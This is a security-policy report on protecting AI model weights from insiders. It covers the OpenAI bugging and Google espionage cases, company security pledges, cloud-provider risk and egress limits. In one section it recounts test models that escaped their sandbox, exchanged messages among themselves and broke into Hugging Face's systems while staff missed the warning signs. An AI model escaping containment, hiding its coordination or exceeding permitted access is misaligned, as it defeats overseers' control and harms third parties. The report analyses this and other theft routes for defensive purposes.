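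Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan on 19 October but changed his mind on 24 November and set a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he thought a case limited to intercepting conversations did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail.

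The two sides disagree about what investigators have found since the arrest. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. On 25 November they asked the court to send him back to jail, and Focal News reports that investigators had found dozens of meeting recordings, many of which might contain trade secrets, and AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. The court was due to hear the request on 3 December. Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) reports that the trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 and that the trial judge was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

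Some of the security lessons from this case hold whatever the verdict. Somebody got a recorder into a room where, prosecutors say, executives discussed unreleased research and briefed government officials. If it was an engineer who had no reason to be there, either the room's access controls did not keep him out or nobody who saw him asked what he was doing. The second would be a failure to challenge a colleague, which also undermines two-person control.

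An employee walking past a conference room in his own office looks like every other employee, and the earlier footage probably did not seem suspicious until staff found the recorder. It would be harsh to say that guards were not paying attention. The Secret Service's earlier encounters with Omar Gonzalez also looked more significant after he climbed the White House fence.

OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the hidden recorder in two days, which is quick, and the arrest came three days before the flight. It is unclear whether staff found the device during a routine search or by chance, for example while reaching behind the television for a cable. A weekly search would find a recorder after three and a half days on average, so a two-day detection is consistent with either explanation.

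The two-day figure is also correct only if nobody recorded meetings earlier. If prosecutors have dozens of recordings, most probably did not come from two days in one room, and somebody may have been recording for much longer before anyone noticed.

After the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have not charged him with taking any of these. A recorder may capture spoken know-how, which RAND considers much harder to protect than weights, but it does not capture the weights themselves.

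### A badge without its owner

Linwei Ding took Google's secrets over a network, and physical security matters to the case mainly because he used it to hide where he was. Google hired him in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the March 2024 indictment, which alleges that Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, while secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded.

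In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. His case is therefore much stronger evidence than Alfozan's that an insider at a leading AI developer stole something valuable. But the verdict does not confirm every detail of the indictment, and the jury did not have to rule on the detail most relevant here.

According to the indictment, in December 2023 another Google employee used Ding's badge to scan into a Google building, making it look as though Ding was at work in the United States when he was in China. The U.S. Department of Justice did not say whether the colleague knew where Ding was or why Ding wanted the favour.

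If the allegation is true, the badge reader worked as designed. It recorded a valid badge, which anyone reading the log later would have taken as proof that Ding had arrived. The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom evaded their supervisors in a similar way, by having colleagues wake them to answer the radio. Both checks could be passed with a colleague's help, and neither involved anyone looking at the person being checked.

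That is worrying for two-person control, which assumes the second employee will treat the check as a duty to the company rather than a favour to a colleague. Someone who will scan a badge without asking many questions might also approve a request without reading it. One alleged incident cannot show how common such favours are, but a company could find out by comparing badge records with camera footage on randomly chosen days.

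Ding made the last of the alleged uploads in May 2023, seven months before the colleague scanned his badge, so the scan did not help him copy the files. A guard comparing faces with badges might have discovered in December that he was abroad, but that would have been too late to prevent the copying.

Google had software meant to detect confidential data leaving its network, but Ding allegedly avoided it by pasting material from the company's files into a notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Unlike the guards at Y-12, Google's staff apparently had no alarm to respond to. Nothing in the Justice Department's summary of the indictment suggests that they received one and ignored it.

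The files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, and did not include model weights. If each of 500 files was 10 megabytes, a generous assumption, Ding moved 5 gigabytes in a little under a year. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 190 years. Somebody stealing weights would have to move data far faster, which would give the company a better chance of noticing. The case shows that an insider could take valuable documents from Google for almost a year, but it is weaker evidence about whether he could have taken a model.

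### Complaints from OpenAI's staff

In November 2026, a few weeks after the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been warning about poor security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The story, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies on five people familiar with the matter. They said employees had taken their concerns to top executives and the board, and that some employees came away believing management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

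The main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and some employees feared that a determined outsider could find it there. The code repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

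OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain model weights or critical details of its models. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. A spokesperson said OpenAI invests heavily in protecting against insiders, criminals and states.

If the company's reply about weights is accurate, an employee who could read the shared code could not simply copy a model. But the reply does not fully answer the complaint, which was largely about technical know-how. No outside inspector has published a check of the company's account.

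The complaints also warrant caution because the five people are anonymous and spoke after the recorder was discovered, when any old warning would look wise. AsiaOne reports that a number of former employees were not surprised by the recorder, but people say this after most scandals. It would help to know how many warnings OpenAI's leaders received and how many they acted on.

The complaints were also less specific than the jeweller's audit at the Louvre. Nobody appears to have predicted a recorder in a conference room, and restricting access to code would not have kept one out.

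A court filing says that Alfozan used an employee AI tool to search for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that is true, he was using the kind of broad internal access that employees had complained about.

According to the five people, the complaints at OpenAI reached the company's leaders directly, unlike the audits that got lost at the Louvre. If their account is right, the leaders understood the concern but gave it a low priority, so better communication would not have solved the problem.

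That may have been deliberate. Restricting access slows researchers down, and a company that falls behind its competitors may have less to protect. Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. His claim is an opinion about the whole industry, not evidence about a particular decision. Still, the project manager at Y-12 reasoned similarly when he postponed fixes to the alarm system so that it could start on time.

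OpenAI has since begun to give security more priority. In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of the people. He did this a month after the Hugging Face incident and before anyone found the recorder. The incident probably did more to persuade the company than years of complaints had.

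### The alerts before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An August technical report from OpenAI lists several occasions when staff learned that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | Who learned it | What happened next |
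|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Models were reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another | An internal team | The models went on doing so |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff | They traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal system | Incident responders | They took the system offline and added protections; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
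| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Incident responders | They stopped the tests and began a wider shutdown |

The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July models had reached the internet again by another route. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated the alarms, found out which test was responsible and learned that the models were using an internal system to exchange messages. Unlike the officer at Y-12 who silenced an alarm without looking, they identified the cause correctly, but they misjudged how serious it was.

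OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. One likely reason is that the alert had an innocent explanation, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking. The uranium thief in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's example got past the radiation monitor because its alarm also had an innocent explanation.

Staff who trace an alert to a hacking test therefore also have to know where the test is allowed to operate and check whether it has stayed there. It is unclear whether the on-call staff had that information on 27 June or had the authority to stop the test themselves. It is also unclear how many similar alerts they had handled in earlier tests, so nobody outside the company can tell whether alarm fatigue played a part.

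Knowledge of the models' behavior was also divided among staff. An internal team knew in May that models were getting onto the internet, and on-call staff knew in June that models were exchanging messages. In early July, OpenAI says, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance, although others at the company had seen it more than a month earlier.

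Dividing the evidence can lead each group to a reasonable decision that is wrong for the company. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a test has become dangerous, and that each of three warnings is five times as likely if it has. A group that sees one warning should put the chance at about 5%, and may reasonably carry on. Someone who sees all three should put it at

(0.01 × 5³) / (0.01 × 5³ + 0.99) ≈ 56%.

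These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the warnings are independent, which overstates their combined weight because the same sort of behaviour produced all of them. The real warnings also varied in strength. But someone who knew about all of them would have had a much better reason to stop the tests than any of the separate groups did. Officials at Y-12 had likewise never added up the faults on their daily list of broken equipment.

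The responders did much better on 5 July. They took the affected system offline the same day, removed the access that models had been sharing, and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But they treated the problem as a fault in one system, and the tests resumed once they had fixed it. The models still tended to look for a way out and soon found another flaw.

This makes it hard to say what stopping the test on 27 June would have achieved. It would probably have prevented the particular events that followed. But if staff had only fixed a flaw and restarted, as they did in July, the models might have got out a week or two later. Stopping would have helped most if it had given someone time to find out what the internal team had seen in May.

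OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is closer to the evidence in saying that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

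Unlike the earlier alerts, the one on 19 July prompted a response. It concerned the models' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. By the next day, responders had stopped the tests, found Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had collected, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had got in touch on 17 July, but as a worried customer asking whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.

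OpenAI had an interest in how the incident was portrayed, partly because state attorneys general were asking about it. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena the same week. OpenAI's report is still fairly good evidence on the dates, since the company admits things in it that make it look bad and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The report is weaker evidence on staff decisions, because METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, assessed how the models behaved but not why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

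### Nobody waved the boss through

Inattention and badly handled alarms both have some counterpart in these four cases, but none involves the third failure, in which staff exempt a senior person from a security rule. Alfozan and Ding were engineers. The complaints about OpenAI's leaders were that they gave security a low priority across the company, not that they broke the rules themselves.

The lack of known security violations by executives at AI companies may only mean that nobody has looked, so it is hardly evidence that these executives follow the rules. Prosecutors investigate suspects, Reuters asked about access to information, and OpenAI's report was about its models. The CIA's treatment of John Deutch became public because an inspector general could interview his lawyers and read their emails. No AI company is known to have published a comparable investigation of its executives.

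The record is also weak evidence of which company has the worst security, because a company that detects or discloses less looks better. Three of the four bodies of evidence concern OpenAI, partly because it found the recorder, called in the FBI and published a long report on its own mistakes. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

The insider cases have a similar bias because they include only people who were caught or accused. If Ding's uploads had stayed hidden, he would not appear in comparisons like this one, and Google's record would look cleaner. For incidents that never reach a court, outsiders depend largely on what the companies have agreed to tell them.

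## What AI companies have promised and whom the promises leave out

Outsiders can rarely see how an AI company guards its model weights, but they can read its promises. These tend to be weakest about the people with the easiest access, including senior executives and the staff of cloud providers.

### Rooms, clearances and escorts

RAND's 2024 report on model weights recommended that companies keep copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, run a programme against insider threats and hire outsiders to attack their defences. For SL5, it also recommended completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them.

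The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because the task force behind it wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force planned for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Every machine on the protected network would be in a "Red Zone", a room built to the US government's rules for handling intelligence secrets. The room would have soundproofed walls, shielding against stray radio signals, and no wireless devices. It would have no windows unless safety codes required them. Each entrance would have two interlocking doors so that nobody could slip in behind a colleague. The weights would be kept in a smaller enclave inside the network, with an egress limit that caps how much data can leave in a given time. Larger transfers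 would have to leave on encrypted physical media, which somebody would have to carry past a guard.

Guards would have five minutes to respond to an alarm where secret material is accessible in the room, and 15 minutes where it is locked away. The attackers in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's hypothetical raid needed 155 seconds in total, so the doors and racks would have to delay thieves much longer than they did in that scenario.

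The draft sorts staff into five levels by access. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a top-level escort, and the draft makes no exception for rank, so a chief executive without the clearance would need one too. Applicants fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the company screens top-level staff again every 13 months.

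Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people, and the company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them. The second person could still approve a request without thinking about it.

The draft has two larger weaknesses. The first is that it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve a secure room, whereas a government agency normally approves rooms for intelligence secrets. Self-assessment of this kind failed at Y-12. The second is that a private company cannot investigate an applicant the way a government can, and the task force leaves open whether private vetting could ever be enough for SL5.

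Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but their names on it do not commit their companies to anything.

### Anthropic's promise, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. One set of measures, called ASL-3, had to leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. ASL-3 did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with resources similar to a state's.

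The same version also narrowed the promise about employees. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. The promise had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes every "sophisticated insider", which the company defines as an insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them.

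The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition covers any engineer who uses those systems every day, regardless of skill. Anthropic therefore promised protection against employees who would first have to gain access to the systems, but not against those who already had it. RAND's scale, by contrast, covers insiders from SL3 upwards. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

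A company may still defend against groups that its promise leaves out. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to require several people's approval for access to weights, make that access temporary and plant fake weights as bait. It also planned to sweep its premises regularly for intruders and hidden listening devices, but it called all of these descriptions non-binding.

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite, in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

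This argument partly holds for theft. A thief who can get an equally good model from a careless company doesn't need to rob a careful one. But the argument fails when one company is clearly ahead, because its weights are then the ones worth stealing. Anthropic accepts this, and promises that if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparably powerful model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

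The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The level of protection it recommends depends on what a model can do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
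| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Fully automate AI research, or greatly speed it up | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, with AI searching them for threats | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on every insider, including the CEO |

In the second row, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for everyone but promises only to maintain about the level of security it already has. The third row is the first place these policies directly address rank. Anthropic writes that controls should stop employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on how people use a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed this part of the rewrite. Such controls are a good idea, given how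 hard the CIA's staff found it to enforce the rules against John Deutch, but they are still only a recommendation and address misuse of a model more than theft.

Some of the smaller changes since February strengthened the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But in February the policy said "separate internal reviewers" would criticise each risk report, and by July Anthropic promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback".

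Anthropic also keeps a roadmap of security goals. It removes details from the public copy to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees. This lets staff notice when the company misses a goal, but an employee who wanted to steal the weights could also learn from it which protections the company still lacks.

### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust, which have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being just as risky.

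The policy has no formal procedure for exceptions. Anthropic promises to record noteworthy departures from the protections it has described and generally to report them in its next risk report. These reports come out every three to six months, so the public could learn of an exception six months after the company made it, which is how long the camera at Y-12 stayed broken.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously and requires that at least one board member receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It has no such requirement for complaints about the chief executive, though a separate Anthropic document on reporting may cover them.

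About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the review explicitly excludes whether those procedures worked. The firm could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without checking whether anyone could steal the weights. An outside review of the substance is required only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

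OpenAI and Google DeepMind give less reason to expect an outside check. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risk, to the chief executive or an appointee, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale to recommend about SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks and about SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

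Both companies also made their promises depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Since Anthropic's rewrite, all three companies have had some version of this condition, which may cause long delays if each waits for the others to act first.

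### The landlords of the weights

A company that rents computing has to put its weights in somebody else's building. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams.
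2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so copies of the weights must sit in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs or rerouting traffic.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights.

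Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no cloud provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly by email that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

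These two replies are compatible, but together they are less reassuring than the first alone, because a standard that Anthropic applies in every building can still leave out the same people in each one.

They then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said the threat was outside the policy's scope and cited a US government definition that covers anyone with authorised access. That is the normal meaning in security, and it includes a technician whom Amazon lets into the server room. Habryka replied that the policy listed "internal employees" and that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read it Karnofsky's way. He thought most readers would expect the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, whereas Karnofsky's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. It would also let Anthropic give its weights to a rival's chief executive without breaking its promise.

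Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights. He said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to use the weights themselves, and was not sure why the policy referred to people with access to the systems that process them.

This helped Habryka's case, because if the exclusion covers only people authorised to use the weights, Anthropic has promised protection against a data-centre manager who can merely reach the machines. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic's promise applied to such people, and said his impression was that the company was well protected against them. But he added that he did not know all the details and that the judgement was not his to make.

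Neither man thought a theft likely. Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve of such a theft. Habryka guessed about a 6% chance that one of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Amazon and Google also have billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, which gives them a strong reason not to steal from it. Habryka said he did not find Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he objected that the written policy did not match what the company was doing.

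A corrupt executive is one danger, but a foreign intelligence service could also bribe or threaten a technician, as the Northern Bank robbers threatened the managers who could open the vault. Version 2.2 also excluded insiders working under a state's control, whoever employed them.

### What cloud staff can reach

Cloud companies say their own staff cannot read customers' data, and they have engineering to back this up. Amazon says its Nitro servers give its operators no way to log in and look at a customer's data. NCC Group, a security firm hired by Amazon, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The design should stop a curious or bribed administrator working at a keyboard.

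It is less convincing against Habryka's attacker. Amazon's engineers wrote the software that keeps Amazon's staff out, so an executive could in principle order them to change it. Many people would have to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or tell someone.

The usual defense against someone who can open the machine is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described TEE.fail, an attack on this protection. For under $1,000, they built a device that fits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors.

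The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that chip makers' security claims for commercial AI chips generally exclude physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the protected area of an ordinary processor to isolate their memory. The draft standard calls for AI chips that resist tampering and decrypt the weights only on the chip, but new security features take years to design.

None of this proves that anyone could take Claude's weights. A large model is spread over many chips, and Claude also runs on chips designed by Amazon and Google, which the researchers did not attack. Anthropic has published a paper on using confidential computing to protect models. Habryka took the paper's recommendations as a hint that the data centres did not yet meet them, which is plausible but only a guess.

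So the dispute is now mainly about facts that nobody has published. It is unclear whether Anthropic can see the camera footage and access logs from its providers' buildings, or would have to trust what the providers sent it. It is also unclear whether anyone has tried to steal a dummy model from one of those data centres with help from staff, which would be the most direct way to find out whether a real model could be stolen like that.

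The 2026 rewrite did not settle the matter either. During the argument, Karnofsky had said he would push for a clearer policy, but also that so much detail was probably a mistake. Three months later, Anthropic replaced much of the detail with descriptions of the arguments a developer should be able to make. Under Anthropic's current recommendations, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, the recommended protections would not have to cover the executives Habryka worried about either.

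### Rules with somebody to enforce them

Other dangerous industries have schemes to enforce security standards, rather than relying on each company's own promises. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven such schemes in the United States, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set them up believed that market forces alone would not produce enough security. Mitch and colleagues found that the schemes depended on an authority with expertise and resources, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps.

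Mitch and colleagues sketched four options for AI security. The strictest is a law that requires developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. A second would make security a condition of selling AI to the federal government, a third would have the industry certify its own members, and the last is self-regulation with some government help. They rated the law highest for security and compliance, but also expected it to cost the industry most. They based these ratings on their judgement of the case studies and interviews, since nobody has tried any of the options on AI companies long enough to measure the results.

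On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among them. In December the White House announced deadlines, giving the companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

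| Element | The strictest option in the RAND study | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by law | A White House task force |
| Requirements | Mandatory standards that include protection against states | Minimum standards for internal controls, due in January 2027 |
| Verification | Inspections, government hacking tests and protection for whistleblowers | Auditors hired by the companies, and board reviews |
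| Penalties | Rising penalties, up to suspending operations | None; the commitments are voluntary |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors before the standards are due. That is a sensible way to meet a tight deadline, but the auditors will start work without a common standard to check against. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the deal as "police yourselves". That is harsh on the audits, but it is a fair description given that the deal lacks penalties.

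The accord also covers AI safety in general, so an auditor could spend the whole visit on how a company tests its models for dangerous behaviour and never check who has access to the server room. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next frontier model by six weeks is ambiguous in the same way. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking. The delay shows that a company will sometimes postpone a release for security without a law requiring it, but it is not evidence that the weights are harder to steal.

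California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does carry penalties. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and to follow what they publish. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions a training run costs. Anthropic addresses this law in a separate document, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

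Strong legal powers don't guarantee effective oversight either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors and binding rules but still missed the guards sleeping at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Whoever checks security at the AI companies will need to see what happens on an ordinary day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and reported that Anthropic had already begun working with some. He wants evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, which should let them notice a propped-open door or a rule that everyone ignores. That access would also make them insiders, whom the company would have to vet and watch like any other insider.

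## Which lessons apply to model weights, and which do not

When a thief copies model weights, nothing goes missing, and the company can never be sure of recovering every copy. Guards at a uranium plant who miss thieves on the way in may still catch them days later, but an AI company has no second chance once a readable copy of the weights has left its control.

Weights also give off nothing that a detector at the exit could pick up. Guards can search people for drives, but they can't tell by looking at a drive whether it holds a frontier model. For research that needs free access to the weights, RAND (2024) suggests a room whose computers have no outside connection, and which nobody may enter or leave with an electronic device. Guards then only have to find devices without checking what is on them, though RAND warns that this may become harder over time.

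Unlike uranium, model weights can be stolen over a network, so a thief never has to come near a guard. Weights also can't stay locked in a vault for months, as uranium can, because a company has to load them onto working chips every day.

People can use a model every day without being able to open the file that holds its weights, so daily use is not a major obstacle to limiting access. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at AI companies would not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. His report suggests letting at most 50 people into the isolated room and at most 20 make copies. Some of the experts RAND consulted said the weights could not be secure unless very few people had access, while others thought a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable.

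Some of the differences help the defender. A company can encrypt its weights so that a stolen drive is useless without the key, a protection that has no equivalent for uranium. The company can also plant fake copies and cap how fast data leaves the building. A stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, though any help it gives with building weapons remains just as dangerous.

### Would guards matter if thieves came over the network?

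One objection to learning from guarded sites is that most thieves of model weights will never visit one. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that damaging attacks typically involve exploiting software or deceiving people rather than breaking into a deep vault. Only seven of the 38 attack methods that RAND lists involve unauthorised physical access. The Google engineer Linwei Ding took his employer's secrets over a network, where a guard could not have seen him.

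The objection is probably right about most attempts today. How long it stays right depends on how fast data can leave. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it is

time = size ÷ speed.

Copying 2 terabytes of weights takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. RAND recommends much tighter egress limits. At SL3, the limit is 1% of the weights per year for researchers who run their own code on them. At SL4, it is 5% per year for all connections out of a protected site.

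A thief may not need all two terabytes, because a compressed version of a model can work nearly as well, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual file size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to take 2 terabytes | Time to take a useful tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
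| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 44 hours |
| 5% of the weights per year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights per year | 100 years | 10 years |

The race between intruder and guards applies here too, and the company wins if someone assesses the alert and cuts the connection before the thief finishes copying. Suppose an alert comes at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. A limit of 10 megabits per second would keep the thief from copying the full file in that time, but not the useful tenth of it.

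The limits also have to apply to all sites combined. If a company keeps its weights at 20 sites and lets 5% of the file leave each site per year, a thief who controls all 20 could assemble the full file in a year and the useful tenth in about five weeks.

A thief who carries the weights out on a drive avoids all of these limits. Copying two terabytes to a portable drive at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. If the weights are already on a drive, the thief only has to walk out, and a ten-minute walk moves the data about 2,700 times as fast as the 10-megabit connection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sends large transfers by encrypted drive, would make such drives a routine sight, though a thief would also need the key.

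Tight egress limits therefore make physical theft relatively more attractive. A hacker with nobody on site may give up, but an intelligence service with agents and money can switch to bribing a technician. Physical access can also help a remote thief. RAND describes attackers who posed as night janitors at a London bank and attached keystroke recorders to its computers. Ordinary robbers have also raided data centres. In 2007 a gang overpowered the guard at one in Chicago and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years.

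So guards matter more as network defences improve, and a company that caps its outgoing data should review the security of its doors. Six measures are worth adopting, either at the doors or in the systems behind them.

### Two people for every copy

Two-person control is meant to stop a lone insider, including a senior one. After Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to sign off on high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, says that two people must authorise access to the company's model weights. Neither example shows that the rule has stopped a theft.

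Similarly, two nurses in a hospital often check a drug before a patient gets it. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports a comparison in which one person caught 54% of wrong vials and two people caught all of them. For errors in calculating the dose, one person caught only 9% and two people caught only 33%.

The difference makes sense, since anyone can read a label but finding a wrong dose requires redoing the calculation. A second approver would probably stop a request to copy weights to a personal laptop. A request to send them to a plausible new data centre is more like the dosing error, because the approver would have to check independently that the data centre was real.

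Other research is less favourable to double checking. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm, partly because most studies did not establish whether the second check was independent. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomised simulation trial, starts from the premise that no empirical evidence favours the independent check, which is hard to reconcile with ECRI's figures. Nurses, however, are looking for honest mistakes. A second person may do more against a deliberate thief, who has to fool or recruit a colleague and may be deterred by the risk.

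The main drawback is delay. RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours before approving changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have time to object. Delay is dangerous in an emergency, so a company should require two people to start a transfer of weights but only one to stop it.

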